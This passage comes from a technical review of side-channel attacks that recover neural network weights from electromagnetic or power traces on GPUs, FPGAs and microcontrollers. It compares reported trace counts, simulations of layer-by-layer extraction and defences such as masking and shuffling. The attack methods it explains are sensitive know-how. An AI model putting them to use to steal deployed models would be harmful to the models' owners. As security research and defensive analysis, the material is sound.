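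An attacker can work on different kernels in a layer in parallel, but must recover the weights within each kernel in order, because each depends on the earlier ones. The largest kernels in VGG-11 have 4,608 weights, according to Qaiss and colleagues. At six minutes per weight, with one GPU per kernel, a layer with kernels this size takes 19 days. The attacker can't start on the next layer until then, because its inputs depend on the result.

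The estimate also assumes that deeper layers are no harder to attack than the first two. Horvath and colleagues expect deeper layers to need no more traces, because their method makes no assumptions about a layer's inputs, but they did not test this. They conclude that they lack the resources to extract a full model, but that a well-funded company or state would have them.

The team reported the leaks to Nvidia, which acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow guidelines to prevent physical access and information leakage. This may help the operator of a guarded machine, but a company that sells drones with its network on board can't prevent buyers from having physical access to the hardware.

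### Adding up the leakage of a warp

BarraCUDA predicts the leakage of one partial sum in one thread. This is simple, but it treats every other thread as noise, even those that multiply the same weight by different inputs. In the 2024 talk, Horvath and colleagues suggested including several threads of a warp, or even several warps, in the prediction. The attacker would still have to guess only one weight, but would need to know more about how the program distributes the inputs.

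Horvath and colleagues put this into practice in *Kraken*. The target was again an Orin Nano, now running at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz. They attacked the first layer of a small network with two convolutional layers of 32 kernels each. Each kernel in the first layer has nine INT8 weights, for a total of 288. The paper also includes an exploratory attack on a Llama language model from a distance.

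The researchers first mapped the chip to decide where to place the probe. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, and the Orin Nano's chip has no metal cover, so they could photograph its circuits without damaging it. The picture showed the SMs and the four parts of each one. They placed the probe at or near one of these parts, because the parts contain the registers where the Tensor Cores store their results.

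The Tensor Core instruction in the first layer multiplies a 16×16 matrix of inputs by a 16×8 matrix of weights. Each row of inputs belongs to a different position of the kernel on the image, and each column of weights belongs to a different kernel. The instruction therefore updates 16 × 8 = 128 running totals, and any one weight affects 16 of them. The attacker adds up the predicted bit flips in those 16 totals:

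$$P(W_j^x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{HD}(s_d^i,\, s_{d+1}^i)$$

Here $W_j^x$ is warp $j$ at moment $x$ in the trace, $n$ is 16, HD is the Hamming distance, and $s_d^i$ and $s_{d+1}^i$ are the old and new totals for input row $i$. The attacker then uses $P$ as the prediction in an ordinary correlation analysis of the measurements at moment $x$.

Suppose there are only three rows, with old totals 0, 1 and 4 and inputs 1, 2 and 5. If the weight is 3, the new totals are 3, 7 and 19. Changing the old totals to these flips 2, 2 and 4 bits, so the prediction for this trace is 8. If the weight is 2, the new totals are 2, 5 and 14. This flips 1, 1 and 2 bits, so the prediction is 4.

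Adding up the bit flips should considerably reduce the number of traces needed. If the 16 totals leak equally and independently, the correlation for their sum is $\sqrt{16} = 4$ times as high as for one of them. The number of traces is inversely proportional to the square of the correlation, so it should fall by a factor of 16. The real gain is probably smaller, because neighbouring kernel positions share some inputs, which makes the totals less independent.

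The other 112 totals belong to other kernels and still act as noise. The scheduler also remains a problem because it may run the same instruction in different clock cycles in different traces. The researchers reduced this effect by averaging each trace over three to five neighbouring clock cycles, so a leak that moves slightly still contributes to the same sample.

This method recovered all 288 weights. The paper gives two different averages for the number of traces needed, 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. The graphs show only individual weights, so we can't tell from them which average is right.

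The 288 weights include the first weight of each kernel, whose scale is hard to determine. The researchers do not report separate results for these 32 weights, so it is unclear how much harder they were to recover.

The program divides the first layer among 16 warps on four SMs. Each SM uses all the weights but works on a different part of the input, so in principle a probe over one SM is enough. In practice, each active SM leaked some weights, but not necessarily all of them. An attacker may therefore have to measure at more than one place, and larger networks would probably require more places.

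### Combining several moments

A kernel slides over the whole image, so the same weight also appears at other moments in the trace. The second method in *Kraken* combines two or three of these moments. For moments $x$ and $y$, it adds the two predictions and calculates a new measurement from the two samples $t_x$ and $t_y$:

$$P_{comb} = P(W_j^x) + P(W_k^y), \qquad t_c = (t_x + t_y)^2$$

The attacker then correlates $P_{comb}$ with $t_c$. The researchers combined the samples by squaring their sum, which worked best of the methods they tried.

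An attack that combines several moments is called a higher-order attack. Cryptographers developed such attacks against masking, a protection that splits a secret into random parts so that no single moment reveals anything about it. The network in *Kraken* is not masked, so each moment leaks the weight by itself, and combining moments is meant to reduce the number of traces needed.

The eighth weight of the first kernel reached rank 0 after about 10,000 traces when three moments were combined. This is the most impressive near-field result, but it applies to one weight, and the paper gives no average for the method.

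It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from combining the moments. If two moments leak equally and have independent noise, adding them doesn't raise the correlation, because the noise grows in proportion to the signal. Combining them may instead help when the scheduler swaps two warps. A prediction for one warp then no longer matches its usual moment, but the sum of both predictions still matches the sum of both samples.

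The position of the probe may also have contributed. The graphs for two and three combined moments come from different SMs, and Horvath and colleagues say that finding the best spot is still the most important factor. Measuring the benefit of combining moments would require comparing the methods on the same traces for many weights.

They mention, but did not try, running the correlation analysis separately at each moment and combining the results afterwards. If the leaks were equal and the noise independent, using two moments would help as much as doubling the number of traces.

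### The need for zero inputs

All these results depend on the attacker controlling the inputs. A Tensor Core instruction of this size can add up to 16 products before it stores a result, but in this network the program loads only four weights from each kernel at a time. The researchers could therefore isolate a single weight by setting three inputs to zero, as they did for BarraCUDA's dense layer.

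Without this control, the attacker would have to guess all four weights together and would probably need more traces. The researchers suggest a compromise in which only two inputs are zero and the attacker recovers the weights in pairs.

For the second layer, the attacker would again have to find images that make the first layer produce zeros in the right places. *Kraken* does not demonstrate this for its own network.

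The Tensor Cores must also keep intermediate results while they add up the products. Each of these might depend on fewer weights than a final result does, so an attacker who could target them might not need the zeros. Exactly how Tensor Cores do the additions is not public, so Horvath and colleagues attacked only the final results in the registers.

### Comparing the trace counts

| | BarraCUDA, Jetson Nano | BarraCUDA, Orin Nano | Kraken, Orin Nano |
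|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic units | CUDA cores | CUDA cores | Tensor Cores |
| Clock frequency | 920 MHz | 625 MHz | 920 MHz |
| Convolutional network | EfficientNet-B0 variant | EfficientNet-B0 variant | Two layers |
| Weight format | FP16 | INT8 | INT8 |
| Reported recovery | 9,564 parameters from two layers | 316 parameters from one layer | 288 weights from one layer |
| Leakage model | One partial sum | One partial sum | 16 partial sums, at up to three moments |
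| Inputs | Known | Known, one channel | Three of every four set to zero |
| Traces per weight | Up to 20 million | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million | 100,000 or 300,000 on average, 10,000 in one case |

In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues compare their average of 100,000 traces with the millions that BarraCUDA required. But the figures in the millions are maximums, and the highest is for FP16 weights on a different board. For INT8 weights on the Orin Nano, BarraCUDA's average was 300,000. *Kraken* also gives two different averages for its own attack. If 100,000 is right, the attack needs a third as many traces as BarraCUDA, but if the other average is right, there is no improvement.

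Even on the Orin Nano, the two attacks were run under different conditions. *Kraken* had a higher clock frequency and attacked Tensor Cores, which do more work in parallel, and both differences should make the attack harder. But its network was much smaller, and its probe was directly over the relevant part of the chip instead of next to a capacitor. The new leakage model may therefore be much better than the averages suggest, or the better probe position may account for most of the gain. Running both leakage models on the same traces would separate the two effects, but the paper reports no such comparison.

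## A few weights, a working copy, or the whole model

The Tensor Core attack in *Kraken* recovered 288 weights, while an ordinary image classifier has millions. Concluding from such a result that the whole model is at risk requires several assumptions. The first is that an attacker who knows the inputs can recover one weight from the traces, use it to calculate the next partial sum, and continue this way through the kernel. The second is that after finishing a layer, the attacker can calculate the inputs to the next one and repeat the process there. The third is that deeper layers need no more traces than the first, and the fourth is that mistakes are too rare or too small to matter. If all four hold, the cost of recovering a network is the cost of recovering one weight multiplied by the number of weights, and anyone with enough money can recover the whole model.

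Measurements on microcontrollers, FPGAs and GPUs support the assumption about single weights, but there is much less evidence for the rest. BarraCUDA's targets had random weights, and the attack on each weight used the true values of the earlier ones, so errors could not spread. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker works through every layer of a trained network and has to rely on his own earlier estimates, including the wrong ones. Three of these researchers, including Horvath, also worked on BarraCUDA.

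### Exact and functional recovery

Exact recovery means that every bit of every weight is correct. Functional recovery means that the copy performs as well as the original even though some of its weights are wrong. Someone attacking a cipher needs to recover the key exactly.

A copy can also perform as well as the original without giving the same answers. Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, separate accuracy, which measures how often the copy is right, from fidelity, which measures how often it agrees with the original. Suppose two classifiers are each right on 90 of 100 images but make mistakes on different ones. They have the same accuracy but agree on only 80 images. For networks that return a number, cryptographers use a stricter definition:

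$$\Pr_{x}\big[\,|f(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

The copy $g$ may differ from the original $f$ by at most $\varepsilon$, except on a fraction $\delta$ of the inputs.

A competitor who wants to sell the copy mainly needs accuracy. Fidelity matters more to an attacker who wants to fool the original with adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to cause a wrong answer. The attacker can build them on the copy and use them against the original.

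### A simulation without noise

Qaiss and colleagues tested their attack on simulated traces, which were better than any probe could provide. Each trace contains the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance for every partial sum, with no noise and perfect alignment. If the attack fails under these conditions, better equipment would not make it succeed.

The main target was a publicly available network with six convolutional layers, two dense layers and about 550,000 FP16 weights. It classifies CIFAR-10 images with 84.45% accuracy. The attacker knows the architecture and, as in BarraCUDA, uses only one position of each kernel on the image. The simulation leaves out the four batch normalisation parameters per channel, which a real attacker would also have to recover.

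In the same noise-free setting, fewer than ten traces are enough to recover a complete AES key, but 150,000 were not enough to recover every weight of the network exactly. The comparison is a little unfair, because the AES attacker only has to target the first round of the cipher, where his input is combined directly with the key. Relatively few traces were also enough to recover the network's first layer completely. The deeper layers were harder, and they have no equivalent in the attack on AES.

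Without noise, the right weight always fits perfectly, so the attacker can choose a wrong one only if its predictions fit every trace just as well. Qaiss and his co-authors found two reasons why wrong weights so often fit this well in neural networks.

### Rounding makes neighbouring weights look alike

The gaps between neighbouring floating-point values widen as the numbers grow. Consider a toy format with three fraction bits. Its values are 0.125 apart between 1 and 2, 0.25 apart between 2 and 4, and 1 apart between 8 and 16. The table compares pairs of neighbouring weights:

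| Weights | Input | Previous sum | Exact new sums | Sums after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.125 and 1.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.625 and 1.75 | 1.625 and 1.75 |
| 1.125 and 1.25 | 1 | 8 | 9.125 and 9.25 | 9 and 9 |
| 1.125 and 1.25 | 1.125 | 0 | 1.265625 and 1.40625 | 1.25 and 1.375 |
| 1.75 and 1.875 | 1.125 | 0 | 1.96875 and 2.109375 | 2 and 2 |

With a previous sum of 8, the weights 1.125 and 1.25 both lead to 9. The chip holds the same bits in both cases, so this trace cannot distinguish the two weights, however good the measurement is. Multiplication alone can also produce the same result for two different weights, such as 1.75 and 1.875. This happens more often when the fraction part of the weight is large, because the product is then more likely to pass the next power of two, where the gaps between representable numbers double.

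FP16 has ten fraction bits instead of three, but the problem is the same. Qaiss and colleagues compared each weight with its nearest neighbours and found that, on average, multiplication gave identical results for about 25% of the inputs. The share was about 50% for the second weight in a kernel, whose product the chip adds to a previous sum. It approached 100% for weights late in long kernels, because the partial sum tends to grow as the chip adds more products.

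Neighbouring FP16 weights near 0.1 are about 0.00006 apart, while neighbouring partial sums between 8 and 16 are about 0.0078 apart, or 128 times as far. With inputs around 1, only about one trace in 128 would therefore show any difference between two neighbouring weights. If the sum is more than ten powers of two larger than the product of the weight and input, neighbouring weights always give the same result.

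Results on real GPUs may be slightly better than these figures suggest. The instruction that BarraCUDA attacked on the Jetson Nano multiplies and adds in one step and rounds only at the end. This avoids some of the collisions in multiplication but not those in addition, which are the main problem late in a kernel.

Different sums can also have the same Hamming weight, so the leakage model loses more information. The Hamming distance has fewer such collisions and gave better results throughout the simulations.

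### Trained networks reduce the variety of their inputs

Correlation analysis needs inputs that vary. Ciphers provide them because they are designed to make data look random. A CIFAR-10 classifier, however, reduces the 3,072 numbers in an image to one of ten answers, discarding much of what distinguishes one image from another. ReLU also replaces every negative value with zero. In deep layers, the input to a given weight may therefore take only a few distinct values across thousands of images. If that input is always zero, the weight never affects the sum, and an attacker cannot recover it from any number of traces.

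Pooling may help the attacker. In the small network, as the number of traces increased, errors fell quickly in the third and fifth convolutional layers but slowly in the second and fourth. The third and fifth layers directly follow pooling layers, which keep the largest of four values, so zeros from ReLU are less likely to reach the next layer. Qaiss and his co-authors do not test this explanation.

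They tested whether random weights are a fair substitute for trained ones by attacking three versions of the network, each with 10,000 traces of random inputs. The first version had weights drawn uniformly between −5 and 5, as BarraCUDA's were. The values passing through it grew, and from the fourth convolutional layer on they exceeded 65,504, the FP16 maximum. The second version had the default starting weights of PyTorch, a common neural network library, and its values shrank towards zero. In both cases the values became less varied, and by the fourth or fifth convolutional layer every recovered weight was wrong. The attack got much further into the third version, which had trained weights.

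A network with random weights is therefore a poor substitute for a trained one, though in the deep layers it makes the attack look harder. It also can't be used to test whether a copy works, because it has no useful behaviour to copy.

With 10,000 traces of the trained network, images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-5M (a collection of five million similar images) led to fewer errors than random pixels in every layer except the second, and the gap was largest in the deep layers. From the fifth convolutional layer on, images that the network usually misclassified were less useful than the others. An attacker would therefore do better with the kind of images the network was trained to classify. These are usually easy to find, but BarraCUDA and most earlier attacks used random inputs.

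The attacker can also choose where on the image to look, which helps because some kernel positions receive more varied inputs than others. Qaiss and colleagues calculated the inputs from the layers already recovered and, for each weight, picked the position with the most distinct values. On VGG-11, an attack with 40,000 traces failed when it used one fixed position. With positions chosen this way, it produced a copy with the original accuracy of 92.78%. Dense layers don't offer this choice, because each weight has only one input.

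### How many traces a working copy takes

Functional recovery is much easier than exact recovery. With the Hamming distance, 5,000 noise-free traces gave a copy of the small network that was about as accurate as the original. The Hamming weight required 20,000. These are the results for the Hamming distance:

| Target | Layers attacked | Secret values | Noise-free traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | First round | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10, for the exact key |
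| Small network | 8 | About 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million weights | More than 200,000 |

The number of layers seems to matter more than the number of weights. ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11 but almost twice as many layers, and the attack on it failed in the second-to-last layer even with ten times as many traces. That attempt took about 2,400 GPU-hours, which would cost more than $5,000 to rent.

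Qaiss and colleagues conclude that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth, but in VGG-11 the growth slows down. The second layer took 500 traces, the third 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. If the number had kept doubling, the eleventh layer would have needed about 320,000, but 20,000 were enough for a working copy of the whole network. Extrapolating from the small network and VGG-11 to ResNet-18's 21 layers gives about 2 million traces, though two networks are a weak basis for a trend.

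In the simulation, deeper layers need more traces than the first, contrary to what Horvath and colleagues expected. BarraCUDA relies on variation in a layer's inputs, and in a trained network that variation shrinks with depth.

### Why small mistakes often disappear

The 5,000-trace copy works although many of its weights are not exact. One reason is that, after rounding, two neighbouring weights may usually lead to the same sum. This makes it hard for the attacker to tell them apart, but it also means that it hardly matters which one the copy contains. In VGG-11, the attack recovered few weights of the second-to-last layer exactly, but many of the others multiply an input that was zero for every image tested, so they had no effect on the answer for those images.

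Small errors can also disappear later in the network. For example, if the correct and incorrect sums are both negative, ReLU turns them both into zero. Qaiss et al. found that ReLU and batch normalisation reduced the share of wrong values, while convolution and pooling increased it, because each output of those two operations depends on several inputs.

They then changed one weight in a kernel of the fourth convolutional layer to the next FP16 value and tracked the partial sums. After a few more additions, over 80% of the sums matched those of the correct kernel, so recovery of the remaining weights could continue almost undisturbed. For the same reason, a later failure rarely exposes an earlier small mistake, so going back to correct it is unlikely to work.

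The size of the mistake probably explains why this differs from the snowball effect that Joud and colleagues described on microcontrollers, where one wrong weight spoils the inputs to the next layer. An error of the smallest possible step in a weight disappears in the rounding, but a wrong sign does not. A single inverted kernel in the last layer clearly lowered the accuracy of the small network's copies from 6,000 and 7,000 traces, although the copy from 5,000 traces was fine. In the simulated attack on GoogleNet by Jap and colleagues, large errors in the biases were enough to ruin the copy.

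The approximate copies were also good enough for making adversarial examples. Examples made on the 5,000-trace copy fooled the original model about as often as examples made on the original itself, and more often than examples made on a substitute trained on CIFAR-10.

An attack that fails partway through the network can still be useful. The attacker can usually tell where the recovery failed, because the best candidate no longer stands out from the others. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers before that point, reset the rest and trained the network on labelled images. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer images they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. They compared this only with training from scratch, but an attacker could instead start from a free network trained on similar images, which might save as much data without any measurements.

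### Adding realistic noise

All these results are for perfect traces. When Qaiss and his co-authors added random noise with a standard deviation of 4 bits, they needed about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000 to get a working copy of the small network. At 8 bits they needed about 400,000, and at 16 bits even 800,000 were not enough.

The noise matched to BarraCUDA's measurements, 850 bits, is far stronger. With random weights, random inputs and the true values of all earlier weights, as in BarraCUDA, the simulated attack used 12.24 million traces. It recovered 85.76% of the 864 weights in the first layer of EfficientNet-B0 and 76.39% of the 288 in the second.

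They then repeated the attack on a trained EfficientNet-B0 with the same noise and number of traces, but used natural images, chose the best kernel positions and let errors propagate. The attack recovered 33.9% of the weights in the first layer (about 293) and 1.74% in the second (5 of 288). The first-layer result was similar to the small network's 38.3%.

The fall from 85.76% to 33.9% is the strongest evidence against the argument that recovering a few weights implies recovering the whole model. However, the trained weights, the natural images and the spread of mistakes all changed at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The percentages also include only exact matches, and the same study shows that a copy can work without every weight matching exactly. Many of the weights counted as wrong might be near misses. But with five correct weights in the second layer, a working copy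 seems out of reach.

### What a well-resourced attacker could do

Horvath and colleagues wrote that attacks on moderate-size models are "well within the capabilities of well-resourced adversaries". They based this on how long each weight takes to recover and on being able to split the work among many computers.

A rough calculation shows how much the deeper layers and the noise add to the work. In theory, the number of traces needed grows with the square of the noise. Scaling up from 400,000 traces at a noise level of 8 bits, a working copy of the small network would take about 4.5 billion traces at 850 bits. If recording 20 million traces takes ten days, as it did on the Jetson Nano, recording 4.5 billion takes about six years. At BarraCUDA's speed, the analysis would take roughly 1,400 GPU-years and cost about $26 million at the rental price that Qaiss and his co-authors give. A state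 could afford that, but would have little reason to spend it on a network that sorts small pictures into ten categories with 84% accuracy.

A better attack could make this estimate far too pessimistic. The simulated attacker uses only one kernel position per weight, even when choosing it carefully. In the small network, a first-layer kernel covers 1,024 positions on every image, and an attacker who could combine them all might need far fewer traces. The gain would be smaller in the last two convolutional layers, which have 64 positions, and zero in the dense layers. The simulation is strong evidence against scaling up the standard attack, but it does not rule out other attacks. Qaiss and colleagues expect that recovering a full model will take new techniques, because better measurements and more traces alone are unlikely to be enough.

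The simulation also covers only FP16. An INT8 network multiplies whole numbers and normally adds the products in 32 bits without rounding. Neighbouring weights then give different sums whenever the input isn't zero, so the rounding problem largely disappears. The lack of variety in deep layers remains, and could be worse because each input has at most 256 possible values. The attacks on the Orin Nano's INT8 weights also rely on zeros in particular places, which would be hard to arrange with natural images. Qaiss and his co-authors leave integers to future work because large mainstream models tend to use FP16. This gap is important for cameras and drones, whose software often uses INT8 to save time and memory.

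### Calculating weights from queries

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, calculated weights from a network's outputs alone, without traces. They treated the network as a cipher whose key is the weights and whose messages the attacker can choose. They expected the attack to work because nobody designs networks to resist it. They called the comparison with a cipher imperfect, since a network may take in a whole image and return a single number.

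The calculation uses the point at which a ReLU switches between zero and a positive output. Suppose a neuron computes $2x_1 - 4x_2 + 1$ before its ReLU. The attacker doesn't know these numbers but finds two inputs at which the neuron switches, $(-0.5, 0)$ and $(1.5, 1)$. Both must satisfy

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b = 0$$

If he sets $w_1$ to 1, the first input gives $b = 0.5$ and the second gives $w_2 = -2$. His neuron is $x_1 - 2x_2 + 0.5$, half the original. The missing factor of two doesn't matter, because ReLU preserves positive factors and he can correct for it in the next layer. He still has to check the sign, since a negative factor would make the neuron active when it should be inactive. The resulting network has different weights but gives the same answers, so even a perfect attack of this kind achieves only functional recovery.

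Without traces, the attacker finds the switching points from sudden changes in the slope of the network's output. According to Coqueret and colleagues, this requires very precise scores, typically 64-bit numbers, and the attacker can't see which neuron has switched. More recent attacks need only the predicted class. One of them recovered the four hidden layers of a perceptron with 935,370 parameters, though not its last layer. Max-pooling makes the attack harder because it can hide a neuron's switch from the output. Work on the method continues, for example in *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026), which uses networks that return several numbers per answer.

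### Using traces only to see which neurons are active

Coqueret and colleagues, who published the final version of their study in 2026, combined this calculation with electromagnetic traces. The traces only have to show whether a neuron is active, which is one bit of information, and the attacker then uses algebra to calculate the weights. Maji and colleagues had earlier used the timing of ReLU in a similar way, but the new attack also works when ReLU always takes the same time.

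The target was a Cortex-M7 microcontroller running ST's X-Cube-AI software, which computes ReLU by copying the input's sign bit into all 32 bits of a mask and then inverting the mask. The result is all 1s if the input is positive and all 0s if it is negative. This 32-bit difference is far easier to measure than the difference between two neighbouring weights.

The attacker records traces for random inputs and uses a clustering algorithm to sort them into two groups. He needs no second device for practice and doesn't need to know at first which group is active. To find a switching point, he takes one image that activates the neuron and one that doesn't, then tests the image halfway between them. He keeps the half of the interval that contains the switch and repeats this about 40 times. Once he has at least as many points as the neuron has unknowns, he solves the resulting equations and moves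 to the next neuron.

To find the signs, the attacker compares neurons within a layer until he knows which are active at the same time. That leaves two possibilities for the whole layer, and the wrong one produces equations in the next layer that don't fit. Pooling layers have no weights, so he only needs to know their inputs. The last layer has no ReLU, so he trains it on the labels the network gave his queries.

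| Network | Parameters | Queries | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron with four hidden layers | 935,370 | 77 million | 97.2% |
| Perceptron with three hidden layers | 1,721,802 | 67 million | 93.2% |
| Shortened MobileNetV1 | 5,234 | 400,000 | 88.4% |

The shortened MobileNet is a trained convolutional network with seven stages before the output layer, and the attack goes through its full depth. When Coqueret and his co-authors gave the copy the original's last layer, its agreement with the original rose from 88.4% to 99.56%, so most of the disagreement came from training the last layer on labels. A network with the same architecture, trained only on the queries and labels, agreed with the original on 21.1% of the test images. Between 97% and 99% of the adversarial examples made on the extracted copy also fooled the original.

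But these extractions assume that a single trace always shows correctly whether a neuron is active. In measurements on 12 neurons, a single trace was right 85.9% of the time. Finding a switching point takes about 40 tests, and at that accuracy all 40 would be right only 0.2% of the time. A majority vote over 13 traces makes each test 99.9% reliable, so about 96% of the switching points are correct. The attacks would then require about 5 million traces for the MobileNet and about 870 million for the larger perceptron. About 4% of the equations would still be wrong, and the researchers only outline how to deal with them. They have measured the signal and simulated the complete attack, but have not recovered a whole network from real traces.

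The attack shares some of correlation analysis's difficulties in deep layers. Some neurons have an input that is almost always zero, and finding enough useful switching points for them can take up to ten times as many queries. Small errors also build up, and in the MobileNet the largest error in a weight rose from 0.000002 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last hidden layer.

The MobileNet has only 5,234 parameters, compared with 11 million weights in ResNet-18. All the networks used 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, and Coqueret and colleagues have not tested the attack on networks with 8-bit weights. On a GPU or FPGA, many neurons go through ReLU at the same time, so their signals overlap, and the researchers leave separating them to future work.

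## Protections and what they cost

Correlation analysis requires a value that depends on the weight and on known inputs, appears at a predictable moment, and produces a signal strong enough to measure. Masking adds fresh random numbers to the values in every run, so the attacker can no longer predict the results. Shuffling and random delays make the timing unpredictable. Shielding weakens the signal, access control keeps the probe away, and secure computation keeps plain values off the chip.

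Most of these ideas come from cryptography, but a network needs protection for longer than a cipher key does. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021) notes that cryptographic devices usually replace their keys, which limits how many traces an attacker can record for each one. A network's weights stay the same, so an attacker can record traces for as long as they have the device.

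### Splitting a sum into random shares

Suppose a circuit multiplies the pixels 10, 20, 30 and 40 by the binary weights +1, −1, +1 and +1. A masked circuit draws a random number for each pixel, say 7, 25, 3 and 50, and subtracts it, which leaves 3, −5, 27 and −10. It then applies the same weights to both sets of numbers:

| Running total after | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
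| Original pixels | 10 | −10 | 20 | 60 |
| Random numbers | 7 | −18 | −15 | 35 |
| Pixels minus random numbers | 3 | 8 | 35 | 25 |

The two results, 35 and 25, add up to the correct 60. The circuit never computes the totals in the top row. The attacker doesn't know the random numbers, which change in every run, so he can't predict either of the other two rows, even if he guesses the right weights.

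Dubey and his co-authors built masking into the binarized FPGA accelerator they had attacked. In *MaskedNet*, an attack succeeded with 200 traces when the random numbers were switched off, but failed with 100,000 when they were on. The adder tree processes the two sets of numbers one after the other, so processing an image takes 7,248 clock cycles instead of 3,192. The circuit also needs 2.7 times as many lookup tables, the basic logic elements of an FPGA.

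Ordinary subtraction still leaks a little information, because how often the result is negative depends on the pixel. If the random number lies between 0 and 255, the result is negative 21% of the time for a pixel of 200 and 92% of the time for a pixel of 20. Ciphers avoid this because their arithmetic wraps around, so 200 − 230 gives 226 instead of −30. *MaskedNet* computes each sign bit together with its opposite to keep the power draw nearly constant. This was only partly successful, and a statistical test could distinguish the two signs after 40,000 traces.

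*BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) masks the whole network, including sign bits, by breaking every addition into operations on single bits. This increased the running time by only 3.5% but the circuit area 5.9-fold. A masked addition takes 100 clock cycles, so the circuit works on 101 neurons in turn to avoid waiting. Storing their unfinished sums accounts for most of the extra area. The 3.5% increase is relative to a slow design that performs one addition at a time. *BoMaNet*'s masked network takes about 2.9 million cycles per image, 400 times as many as the one in *MaskedNet*, but uses about a fifth of the area.

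*ModuloNET* (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) changed the network instead, making it use modular arithmetic, as ciphers do. This design needed 43% fewer lookup tables than *BoMaNet* and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The paper also tested a masked binarized convolutional network, which needed 1.9 times as many lookup tables as the unprotected version and took 0.5% longer to run.

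Masking can also be done in software, but *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues, 2022) reports that it makes a network two to five times slower. The processor can also undo some of the protection. In *Masking Out of Order*, Desmet, Kundu and Verbauwhede (2026) measured leaks from masked cryptographic software on processors that reorder instructions to save time. They did not study neural networks, but masked networks on such processors could have the same problem.

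### Putting the shares back together

Two-share masking protects each moment of the trace separately, so an attacker can try to combine the leakage of both shares. Suppose the secret is one bit, and the chip stores a random bit and a masked bit that are equal if the secret is 0 and different if it is 1. The two bits then contain either zero or two 1s if the secret is 0, and exactly one if it is 1. The average number of 1s is one in both cases, so ordinary correlation analysis doesn't reveal the secret. But an attacker who subtracts this average from each measurement and squares the result gets 1 when the secret is 0 and 0 when it is 1.

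This attack works when both shares leak at the same time. If they leak at different moments, the attacker subtracts the average signal at each moment and multiplies the two results. The product is positive when the bits are equal and negative when they differ. Horvath and colleagues adapted this kind of attack to a neural network running on a GPU without masking.

The squaring attack on *MaskedNet* succeeded with about 3,700 traces, whereas the ordinary attack failed even with 100,000. Masking still increased the number of traces needed 18-fold. The quiet board helped the attacker, because combining two measurements also multiplies their noise. When noise dominates, doubling it increases the number of traces needed about 16-fold, compared with fourfold without masking. Masking therefore protects noisy chips much better than quiet ones. Splitting values into more shares would force the attacker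 to combine more measurements, but would also make the circuit larger.

Masking also assumes that the two shares leak independently. In *Bake It Till You Make It* (2024), Mehta, Hashemi and colleagues broke this assumption with heat. They rebuilt ModuloNET from its published description, fixed a leak they found in the process, and confirmed that the result was secure at normal temperature. They then heated the chip by repeatedly writing alternating 1s and 0s into the memory that holds the network's inputs, so an attacker who controls the inputs needs no external heater. The masked network began to leak, and they used the leak to recover secret weights.

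### Shuffling the nine products of a kernel

A chip can compute the nine products of a 3×3 kernel in any of 362,880 orders. If it uses a new random order in every run, a given product appears at a given moment in only one run out of nine. The correlation at that moment falls to a ninth, so the attacker needs 81 times as many traces. With $p$ equally likely positions, the attacker needs $p^2$ times as many traces.

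A method with less overhead keeps the products in order but starts at a random one and returns to the first after the ninth. This allows only nine orders, but each product is still equally likely to be in any position, so the factor remains 81. Dubey and colleagues applied this method to the neurons of a masked neural network on an FPGA and calculated a factor of 1,024², or about a million. The hardware only has to start reading the weights at a random address, which took 16 extra lookup tables.

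These factors apply if the attacker examines one moment at a time. If he adds up the measurements from all nine positions, the sum always contains the product he wants, along with nine times as much noise variance. The correlation then falls to a third instead of a ninth, and he needs nine times as many traces instead of 81 times as many. For 1,024 positions, the factor would be about a thousand instead of a million. An attacker could also analyze the frequencies in each trace, which depend much less on when an operation happens. Dubey and his co-authors tested for leaks in the frequencies and found none in two million traces, but their network was masked as well as shuffled.

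Shuffling a kernel's products also doesn't change the time at which their final sum is computed. If an attacker sets eight of the nine inputs to zero, that sum equals the remaining product, whatever the order. According to *Make Shuffling Great Again*, Brosch and colleagues added a measure to prevent this use of zeros. They also shuffled the neurons, which varied the timing of the final sums, and estimated that attacking even a network with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons would take about 47 million traces.

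#### Keeping the order secret

The usual way to choose a random order is the Fisher–Yates algorithm. For nine products, it picks a random position from 0 to 8 and swaps the product there with the last one, then does the same for the remaining eight, and so on. To pick the position, the program divides a random number by nine and keeps the remainder. Ganesan and colleagues showed in *BlackJack* (2023) that the power draw of this division reveals the remainder, so an attacker can put the pieces of each trace back in order. They proposed a separate circuit for shuffling, which general-purpose microcontrollers don't have.

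In *Make Shuffling Great Again*, Puškáč and colleagues protect the division in software. Suppose the random number is 14, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by nine. The protected program first multiplies 14 by a secret number, say 2, and adds a random multiple of nine. Dividing the result by nine leaves a remainder of 1. The program then multiplies this remainder by 5 to get the position, 5. This reverses the multiplication by 2 because 2 × 5 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by nine. The last multiplication uses only doubling, addition and subtraction, so there is no second division to attack.

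One protection was tested on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller running a perceptron with seven inputs and layers of five, four and three neurons. A few hundred traces were enough to recover a weight from the unprotected network, but 50,000 traces of the protected network revealed only the weight's sign. The protection made the network take 4% to 10% longer to run.

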